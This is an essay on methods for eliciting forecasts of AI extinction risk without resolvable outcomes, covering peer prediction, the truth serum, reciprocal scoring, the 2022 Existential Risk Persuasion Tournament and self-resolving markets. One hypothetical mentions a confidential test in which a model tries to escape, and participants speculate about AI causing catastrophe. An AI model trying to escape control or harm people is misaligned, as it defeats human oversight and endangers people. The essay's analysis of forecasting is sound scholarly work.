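| Payment rule | Pay per round if everyone gives the same report | Expected pay if everyone is honest | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | $0.91 | About 46% all M&M's, about 5% honest |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | About 36% all gummy bears, under 4% honest |
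| Four players, anyone can gain by leaving a unanimous report | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split, none honest |
| Four players, unanimous reports pay little | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% all M&M's, none honest |

The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on an uninformative report, but they didn't make players honest. Many seemed to answer almost at random. When players received a flat 90 cents a round regardless of what they reported, two-thirds told the truth throughout the game.

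This is strong evidence that an honest equilibrium can exist without people choosing it, but weaker evidence that a flat fee is best for forecasting. The players on flat pay were alone and couldn't see or copy anyone else's reports, and telling the truth took no effort because they only had to name their candy. Forming an honest credence in extinction may take days of reading, and a flat fee gives people no extra reason to do that reading. People would also have less opportunity to learn to coordinate in a survey they answer only once.

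Other studies are more favorable. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on their online polling platform. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) calls the overall results mixed and suggests that they depend on details such as whether uninformative equilibria exist.

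Researchers have tested the truth serum mainly in surveys on subjects people might lie about. In the best-known study, Leslie John and colleagues asked more than 2,000 psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. They told some respondents that donations to charity on their behalf would depend on the truth serum, which rewarded honest answers. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true rate, but people have little reason to confess to fraud they didn't commit, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

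Two studies of generosity had a better benchmark, because they also measured what people did with real money.

| Study | Real money | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical question with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010), share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The truth serum removed almost all the exaggeration in one study and less than half of it in the other. But in both studies the researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work just as well if the researchers never calculated a score, as long as people believed them. What they told people may also be untrue, since honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the method's assumptions hold.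 In at least one study, honest participants didn't maximize their expected payments.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments avoided this by not telling participants that honesty would be rewarded. Participants said which names they recognized from a list that included made-up ones, and saw their truth-serum score after every answer. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the experiment went on, which is some evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty.

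The results for forecasting are less impressive. When Michael Lee and colleagues used the truth serum to predict American football games, the participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts. In a study of geopolitical forecasts, Debmalya Mandal and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between several versions of peer prediction, and every group did worse than random guessing. These participants may have had no useful knowledge to reveal, in which case paying them to be honest could not make their forecasts accurate.

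Payments might still help by making people work harder. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues asked people to guess which of two boxes was the real one. Participants could draw marbles from the real box as evidence if they first did some tedious extra work. Some earned money by betting on how others would answer, under a method based on the same idea as the truth serum. They did more of the extra work than people on a flat fee, but less than those whose pay depended on the correct answer, and people who did more work guessed better. The researchers explained the payments in full and never told anyone that honesty was best, so this is better evidence for the method itself than most truth-serum studies provide.

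### Do the assumptions hold for extinction?

A common prior seems especially unlikely. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with a common prior can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge, a result Srinivasan, Karger and Chen use as a starting point. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's views and still disagreed enormously. Either they started from different priors or they weren't updating as the theory requires, and the truth serum's guarantee depends on both a common prior and correct updating. Lehmann found no study that reported checking whether participants had a common prior, although answers to the truth serum make this easy to check.

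Even methods that protect unpopular opinions can discourage people from honestly reporting what they learn from private evidence. Suppose a researcher in the running example finds reassuring public evidence, then sees a confidential test in which a model tries to escape. The researcher is now worried, but colleagues haven't seen the test, so each of them is still 71% likely to report reassuring evidence. Under Miller and colleagues' method, the researcher can expect −0.60 for reporting "reassuring" and −0.67 for reporting "worrying". The honest report scores lower because the method rewards people for revealing evidence that helps predict what others will report, and the confidential test doesn't help predict that. Waggoner and Chen's proof that no method can always do better than common knowledge relies on a participant who, like this researcher, knows more than everyone else.

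The truth serum also needs a large group. On a panel of 20, an answer with a predicted share of 3% has an information score of about 0.51 if one person chooses it and 1.20 if two people do. A survey of thousands of AI researchers avoids this problem, but most of those researchers know little about extinction. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version that works with just three people, but only for questions with two possible answers.

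All these methods assume that participants care only about their payment. But many people who study AI risk also hope their answers will persuade governments to regulate AI, or not to. A few dollars or a better position in a ranking may not matter much to someone who thinks the survey could help prevent extinction.

Even if every assumption held, the payments would encourage only honesty. In the running example, researchers' evidence was related because it depended on whether AI was dangerous or safe. Suppose instead that it depended on whether a frightening film about AI had come out that year. Such a film comes out in half of all years, and 55% of researchers find the evidence worrying in those years, compared with 15% in other years. The probabilities are the same as before, so Miller and colleagues' method and the truth serum would pay the same amounts. Researchers would have the same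 incentive to tell the truth about how worried they were, but their answers would depend on the film and wouldn't help organizers learn whether AI was dangerous.

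## Reciprocal scoring and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

How much peer prediction reveals about the truth depends on who the peers are. *Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of people with accurate track records. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and the Forecasting Research Institute used a version of it in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have been better forecasters or may only have known more about what the others thought.

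### Predicting the other team

In reciprocal scoring, organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Members of each team share information, and then everyone gives a forecast. The closer a forecast is to the other team's median, the larger the prize. As with other kinds of peer prediction, organizers can score forecasts without waiting for an outcome.

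*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why reciprocal scoring might lead to accurate forecasts: if each team expects the other to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on. But teams could also coordinate on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Whichever number all three choose, nobody gains by changing their answer.

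Now suppose Anna always does the serious modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the tournament does. A lazy answer can no longer win, so Bob and Charlie will do the work too if the prize is large enough and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

This argument depends on the rule that all the answers must match. When forecasters try to match a median, one conscientious person isn't enough. If eleven members of a twelve-person team answer 0 and Anna answers 500 million, the team's median is 0, and the other team does best by answering 0 too. Seven of the twelve would have to do the modeling before the median reached 500 million. Karger and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the median rule, but they expect it to produce more effort in practice, which is plausible for experienced forecasters who enjoy the work.

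### What a worried forecaster should report

In their formal model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Someone who reports $f$ receives

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e).$$

Here $\theta$ is the best possible forecast, $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and $C(e)$ is the cost of putting in effort $e$. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and $\pi$ is the size of the prize. (The studies use the median instead of the average, so that a few extreme forecasts don't matter.) The best report is

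$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi},$$

where $E$ means what the forecaster expects. It is a weighted average of their own estimate and their expectation of other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues leave out the division by $\alpha+\pi$.

In the model, each forecaster gets one piece of evidence that is correct on average and becomes more precise with effort. Someone whose evidence points to 20% therefore considers 20% the best guess for both the truth and the average of the other forecasts. Forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate, and a larger prize makes them work harder without changing this.

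A forecaster who is worried about AI extinction probably doesn't expect other people to agree. Suppose their credence is 20%, they expect a median of 4%, and they give the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Their best report is

$$\frac{1 \times 20\% + 3 \times 4\%}{1+3} = 8\%.$$

Without the division, the report would be 32%, higher than both numbers. Raising the prize to nine times the weight lowers the report to 5.6%. The organizers' main way of encouraging effort therefore also encourages people to misreport their beliefs.

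It can also make a divided group look united. If 60% of forecasters have a credence of 4%, the rest have 20%, and everyone expects a median of 4%, the forecasters at 20% will report 8%. The median is 4% with or without the prize, but the average falls from 10.4% to 5.6%, and the gap between the two camps shrinks from 16 percentage points to 4.

### Bias, secrets, laziness and cheating

Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises whenever forecasters expect others to be biased. They propose recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. This is hard to do for AI, because a safety researcher may admire how well superforecasters predict elections and still expect them to underestimate a technology with no precedent.

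A second concern is that reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language should ignore it if nobody on the other team will have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem for secrets, however. If each person has a 0.1% chance of learning about an unpublished test result from an AI company, there is a 95% chance that the whole team will miss it. Even someone who did learn about it would have to persuade many teammates before the team's median forecast moved.

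To prevent laziness, organizers can choose people who care about their reputations, require everyone to contribute to the discussion, and have judges rate the written explanations. These measures reward effort directly, so they would also help in a survey without scoring.

Finally, friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. Organizers can keep team membership secret, watch for suspicious reasoning, or compare each forecast with those of several teams or randomly chosen individuals. Even without an agreement, someone who learns the other team's current median can copy it.

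### A test with short-range questions

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles of their forecast, ranging from the 5th to the 95th.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could win $100 prizes for accuracy, and the second could win them for forecasting close to a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third was a control group, in which the prizes went to random participants. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the control group's mean. Lower is better, and even the control group's median is negative because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised its mean.

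| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of all five numbers | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored by outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored by the panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The two scored groups made about equally accurate best guesses, and both did better than the control group by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. On the secondary measure, which used all five numbers, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes.

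That small deficit may not reflect worse forecasting. The secondary measure penalizes each of the five numbers for its distance from the truth, so it rewards narrow ranges even from people who are very uncertain. The group scored by outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

The experiment shows that people will work as hard to match a trusted panel as they will to match reality. It provides much less evidence about whether two groups can find the truth by predicting each other, because the scoring went only one way. Participants tried to predict the superforecasters' forecasts, while the superforecasters' own prizes depended on actual outcomes. A panel forecasting extinction would have no such outcomes to keep its forecasts accurate.

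The participants also had good reasons to trust the panel. Their instructions described superforecasters as very accurate and presented accuracy as the best way to win, and participants had little reason to suspect bias on a topic like the weather in Sydney. Each question came with a link to past data, so careful research would have led most people to similar answers, whereas people who research AI extinction carefully still reach very different ones.

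### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19. They also predicted how many people would die under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

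The wording avoided the confounding that makes a helpful AI pause look dangerous. Forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same, so they didn't need to consider what they could infer about the pandemic from the government's decision. Organizers could ask about an AI pause in the same way, because reciprocal scoring doesn't require anyone to observe the hypothetical outcome.

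| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

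The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They had no contact, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news, so some of this agreement probably came from shared sources.

Nobody can check the ranking directly, so Karger and colleagues compared it with later research. That research supported the forecasters' view that bans on large gatherings had relatively little effect, but it found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy they favored most. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that US governments issued.

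The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. The total reached 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters were skilled and were making short-range predictions about a disease with plenty of data, but their scores did not reveal an error that both teams shared. The ranking of policies could still be right, since someone can underestimate a pandemic and correctly judge that masks help more than contact tracing.

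An anonymous survey afterwards found some of the distortions the model predicts. Of the 19 respondents, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the difference was only about 15% on average. Seven respondents said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked.

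### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read what other teams had written and revise their forecasts again.

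The organizers scored questions that would resolve by 2030 against outcomes and used reciprocal scoring for later years. For each long-range question, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reciprocal score rewarded *intersubjective accuracy*, or skill at predicting other people's forecasts. Asking for both improved on the 2021 method, because someone with a credence of 20% could report it and separately predict a median of 4%. But the score therefore gave participants no direct reason to think hard about their own forecasts.

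Participants could also earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded others, provided they also predicted other people's forecasts well. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues suggest extending intersubjective scoring to other judgments, such as which questions are informative and which policies would reduce a risk the most.

### What the participants forecast

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

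| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times as high for 2100. Most of that eightfold gap concerns whether there will be a catastrophe at all. The experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth, so the groups seem to have had fairly similar views about how often a catastrophe would turn into extinction. (These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual's opinion.)

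Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, partly because killing almost everyone would be difficult in practice. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes have about ten thousand members. Another argued that AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. More worried participants replied that AI wouldn't have to hunt anyone, since it might, for example, remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or use technology nobody has thought of yet.

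Some of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070.

| Median among people who answered the survey | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
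| Extinction by 2200, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The groups are much closer when they assume the same technology and their forecasts cover another century. The later adversarial collaboration had a similar result. Ezra Karger says in an interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or certain other terrible outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

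The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%), but they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%). Both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or of 100 new researchers, so a policymaker deciding only where to spend a little more money wouldn't have needed to settle the dispute about probabilities.

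For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, though Karger at one point in the interview gives these as the figures for AI. He also warns that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very small probabilities, and the tournament's public survey supports this.

### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, even with money available for persuading others, the two groups had hardly moved toward each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article about the tournament, argues that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them.

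The article's evidence is that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits the explanation, but we would also expect it from people who sincerely believe that AI will not become dangerous until after 2030.

Some of the obstacles were practical. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. Teammates were a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes were hard to follow. Another participant could remember changing their mind in many conversations but never in an online comment thread.

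Participants also dropped out (about 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters), so there were fewer experts to argue with by the end. If the experts who stayed were unusually committed to their views, agreement would have been even less likely.

Better discussions might have helped, but probably not very much, since the adversarial collaboration provided them and barely moved either group.

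### The best predictors were less worried

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The difference was especially large for extinction from AI. Here are the medians for 2100, with the number of people in brackets:

| | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% (88) | 0.088% (16) |
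| AI extinction, AI experts | 3% (29) | 0.24% (5) |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% (88) | 1.82% (16) |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 12% (30) | 3% (5) |

If predicting other people and predicting the world take the same skill, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. To predict both groups, a participant has to understand arguments they reject and be comfortable with small probabilities. Someone who never uses numbers below 1% would overestimate most extinction risks and other people's estimates of them. This might explain why the pattern wasn't limited to AI, and why people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats.

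Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are better at short-range forecasting, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range questions. The tournament found no relationship between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction, but this doesn't settle the question. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with short-range accuracy and −0.4 with estimates of extinction risk, and nothing else connected short-range accuracy to those estimates, the expected correlation between them would be only −0.12. Chance variation could easily obscure a correlation that small among 169 people.

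Superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores may also reflect their familiarity with one another. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say without knowing more about AI.

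This doesn't explain why the pattern also appeared within each group, but projection might. People often assume that others think as they do, and the 2025 article reports that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People with very low estimates may underestimate others' forecasts, but many scoring rules would barely penalise them for it. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.38%, and one person predicts that it will be 3.8% while another predicts 0.038%. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the first is off by 3.42 percentage points and the second by 0.342. A squared penalty, like the one in the 2021 studies, would be 100 times as large for the first person. Worried people would then get worse scores even if they understood others just as well as the sceptics did. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale would remove the sceptics' advantage.

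Conformity could produce the same pattern. A participant who pays close attention to others' views may predict those views well and also move their own estimate toward the group's. The five experts with the best scores had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, far below the other experts' and close to the superforecasters'. They may have understood the superforecasters' arguments and found them convincing, or they may have agreed with the superforecasters from the beginning.

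That group had only five people, so its median is one person's answer and is weak evidence. The superforecaster result is somewhat stronger because it is based on 16 people, but their estimates were already low. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including the Samotsvety team and the Metaculus crowd, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that this selection was small and possibly biased. The evidence might justify lowering an estimate of extinction risk slightly, but not replacing 3% with 0.24%.

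### Do people who match the crowd forecast better?

Researchers can test intersubjective measures on questions that have resolved. Witkowski and colleagues tried their proxy scores on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found them about as useful as outcome-based scores for judging forecasters when there were only a few questions. As with WOMAC, the likely reason is that a crowd's average is less noisy than a single outcome.

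The psychologists Mark Himmelstein, David Budescu and Emily Ho also found that people whose forecasts were close to the crowd's tended to prove more accurate when the questions resolved. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found the same relationship in cancer diagnosis, general knowledge and geopolitical forecasting.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared many ways of identifying good forecasters. Measures that didn't use past accuracy had a median correlation of about 0.20 with forecasting performance. Intersubjective measures and behavioral ones, such as how people update their forecasts, were among the best of these. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in performance, so most of these measures are poor predictors of how well any individual will forecast. With enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein would recruit thousands of forecasters and test them on questions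 that resolve.

A simple calculation shows why agreement with others can indicate skill. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $a$, other people answer it correctly with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the person agrees with someone else is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-p) + a(2p-1).$$

If others are right 70% of the time, a person who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of questions, and a person who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. But if others are right only 30% of the time, those rates fall to 38% and 46%, so the worse forecaster agrees more often.

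Crowds are usually right about the kinds of question in these studies, but nobody knows whether they are right about extinction. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated AI progress, so people who matched the typical forecast did worse than those who expected faster progress.

Most of this research also measures whether people agree with others, while the tournament measured whether they could predict others' forecasts. A person who gives extinction a 20% chance but correctly predicts the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would do badly on a test of agreement and very well on a test of prediction. There is much less evidence about whether people who predict others well are also more accurate. Karger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people predicted one another's guesses about box-office revenue, but it had only 167 participants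 and no control group.

The tournament will provide better evidence as more of its questions resolve. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. Researchers can then check whether the people who best predicted others' forecasts in 2022 were also best at forecasting events eight years away, and eventually 28.

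## Prediction markets that settle without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring keeps two teams apart so that neither can copy the other. In a *self-resolving market*, everyone can see the earlier forecasts, and organizers pay each trader according to a later forecast. Organizers could run such a market on extinction and pay traders within days. But traders may try to match one another's opinions instead of predicting the event. A well-informed trader whom nobody believes may lose, whereas an ordinary prediction market would still pay that trader when the event happened.

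### How the market pays

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a version with a proof that honesty can be an equilibrium. It has four steps:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever they know, and reports a new probability. Nobody trades twice.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small probability $\alpha$.
3. When it ends, the last $k$ traders receive a flat fee.
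4. The organizers pay everyone else for how far they moved the forecast toward the final one.

If a trader moves the forecast from $p$ to $q$ and the final forecast is $r$, the payment is

$$r \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Each trader earns the amount by which their forecast improves the log score, calculated with the market's final forecast in place of the outcome. A trader who moves the market from 5% to 8% earns about 0.018 if it ends at 10%, loses about 0.012 if it ends at 4%, and breaks even if it ends at about 6.4%. A trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so in the uninformative equilibrium, where everyone does this, nobody after the first trader earns anything.

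The payments also have a known limit. If the market opens at 5% and ends at 10%, the scored traders can earn at most 0.021 points in total, however many trades they make. At $100,000 a point, that is about $2,100, plus the flat fees.

Scoring everyone against the same final trader is important. Organizers could pay people sooner by comparing each one with the trader $k$ places later, but if $k$ is even, traders could alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each would then earn an infinite payment for reversing the previous forecast and matching the later one.

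### Why a later trader can stand in for the truth

The last trader has seen every earlier report and has some evidence of their own. If a trader reports honestly and later traders believe the report, the final forecast should equal that trader's credence on average, because a trader who expected it to be higher should already have raised their credence. Predicting the final forecast would then be the same task as reporting a true credence.

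But traders can also influence the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50% and a trader's evidence justifies either 49% or 99%. The next trader knows very little and will accept almost any report. If the evidence justifies 49%, reporting 49% earns practically nothing. Falsely reporting 99% earns about 0.64, because it moves the market a long way and the next trader, accepting the report, leaves the final forecast at about 99%.

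In a market on an unlikely event, this temptation is mostly to report too high a probability. If the current forecast is 5% and everyone would believe the next report, a trader who falsely raises it to 50% earns 0.83, while one who falsely lowers it to 0.1% earns less than 0.05.

Organizers could prevent this by hiding a trader's report from the person who will settle it, for example by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. Traders would then be tempted to hedge toward the common prior. In the earlier peer prediction example, a researcher starts out thinking that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and worrying evidence raises the chance of danger to 79%. If the other market's last trader has only one piece of evidence, the researcher should expect that trader to report 55% on average, and will earn the most by also reporting 55%. With ten pieces, the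 best report is 72%, and it approaches 79% as that trader's evidence accumulates.

More evidence also protects against lies, because a false report matters less to someone who has seen fifty others. Srinivasan and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers both temptations. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a trader's credence and the final forecast they expect. If the person who settles the market has $k$ pieces of evidence that the trader lacks, then

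$$|\Delta| \le \frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k.$$

Here $\eta$ is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence can have, whether the claim is true or false. The other symbol, $\delta$, measures how informative each trader's evidence is at a minimum. For evidence with possible values $x$, they require

$$\sum_x \sqrt{P(x\mid\text{true})\,P(x\mid\text{false})} \le 1-\delta.$$

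If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, it is useless and the sum is 1. In the running example the sum is about 0.906, so $\delta$ is about 0.09. Evidence that appears 57% of the time if the claim is true and 43% if it is false has a $\delta$ of about 0.01.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a tolerated gap of 0.01, or one percentage point, the formula requires 52 further pieces of evidence if $\delta = 0.1$ and 538 if $\delta = 0.01$. Each trader brings one piece, so that many traders must come after anyone the organizers score. The theorem limits the gap without guaranteeing exact honesty, but Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that if $k$ is large enough, honesty is strictly the best choice for a trader who expects everyone else to be honest.

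A market with $k = 538$ would need more people than the roughly 340 experts on the LEAP panel at its launch. Random stopping can also end a market before anyone qualifies for a score, in which case everyone receives the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting the stopping probability $\alpha$ to $1/(T+k)$, where $T$ is the number of traders the organizers hope to score. With $T = 100$, about 29% of markets would end this early if $k = 52$, and 57% if $k = 538$.

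### Do the conditions hold for extinction?

Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using self-resolving markets to decide how relevant one claim is to another. They concluded that the markets are truthful only if traders have a common prior, though the markets might be useful even without a guarantee of truthfulness.

In the divided group from the discussion of reciprocal scoring, 40% of forecasters have a credence of 20% in extinction from AI and the rest have 4%. If neither camp treats the other's reports as evidence, a worried trader who expects everyone else to be honest sees a 40% chance that the final forecast will be 20% and a 60% chance that it will be 4%. Their best report is the weighted average, 10.4%, and so is a sceptic's. The market would then show a probability that nobody believes, and whether it stays there depends on what traders expect later traders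 to do.

The theorem also requires each trader's evidence to be independent of everyone else's, once we know whether the claim is true. But most evidence about AI extinction is public papers and arguments. Suppose a report should triple the odds of extinction, raising a 1% estimate to 2.9%. If five traders have read it, and each treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence, they will triple the odds five times and reach 71%. The market would reward the early traders for moving toward 71%.

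Taken literally, the independence assumption implies far more knowledge than anyone has. In the running example, someone who pooled 50 researchers' evidence would have well under a 1% chance of mistaking dangerous AI for safe AI or the reverse. The last trader's forecast can replace the true answer because the group almost knows the answer by then. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far from knowing it.

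A more realistic assumption is that people have evidence about how dangerous AI is, and that the outcome also depends on luck and politics. The argument should still work if the traders' evidence is independent given the level of danger. The final forecast would then stand in for the best estimate anyone could make today, which is probably the most we can ask for. But the market still wouldn't penalize a mistake that all the traders share, because the last trader would share it too.

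Small probabilities cause problems even if the other assumptions hold. A tolerated gap of one percentage point is larger than the superforecasters' whole estimate of 0.38%. Reducing the gap to a hundredth of a point requires less than twice as much evidence, with the number of pieces rising only from 52 to 95, or from 538 to 996. The payments are a bigger problem. Moving the forecast from 0.1% to 1% earns 0.014 points if the market ends at 1%, while moving it from 50% to 60% earns 0.020 if the market ends at 60%, even though the first change may matter much more to a government.

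One careless trader can make accurate forecasting unprofitable. Suppose someone correctly moves the forecast from 1% to 0.5%. They earn about 0.0015 if the last trader agrees, but lose about 0.030 if the last trader types 5% instead of 0.5%. A one-in-twenty chance of that mistake would wipe out the expected profit. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final forecasts, which would reduce the effect of occasional mistakes.

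They also warn that probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit for quantities where rare disasters matter most, such as deaths from AI. When a forecast is already very close to 0 or 1, the number of traders needed to keep the gain from lying small can change sharply. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that there is then little practical need for more forecasts. This makes sense for many questions, but not for extinction, where people disagree about such small probabilities.

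If a market runs for several years, later traders can learn from new AI systems and accidents as well as from one another, so today's traders have a reason to anticipate that evidence. But nobody gets paid if humanity goes extinct before the market closes. Suppose a trader gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance, including 5% before the market closes in 2036. The payment only matters if humanity survives until then, so the relevant probability is $0.15/0.95$, or about 16%. A market that closes within a week avoids this bias but gives traders no chance to learn from new events. Neither kind of market gives traders much reason to consider a sudden takeover without warning signs, unless they expect later traders to take the possibility seriously.

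### Manipulation

If a market pays everyone at its closing price, a rich trader can push the price wherever they like, and other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back. An AI company might want to lower the estimate of extinction risk this way, or a campaign group might want to raise it.

Random stopping makes manipulation harder. If 10 out of 100 traders are manipulators, there is roughly a 10% chance that the last trader is one of them. Suppose honest traders would report 2% and a manipulator reports 50%. If the last trader is honest, the manipulator loses about 0.6 points, and the next trader gains about the same amount by moving the forecast back to 2%. Even with a 10% chance that the market ends at 50%, this correction earns about 0.41 points on average. Honest traders therefore have a good reason to correct manipulated forecasts, as long as they expect most of the others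 to be honest.

The other forecasters have no reason to move the forecast all the way back to 2%. With a 90% chance of ending at 2% and a 10% chance of ending at 50%, the expected final forecast is 6.8%, so that is the best report. A small group of manipulators could therefore more than triple the estimate even if none of them reports last. Pushing the estimate down is harder. If the same ten people reported 0.01%, the best report would fall only to 1.8%.

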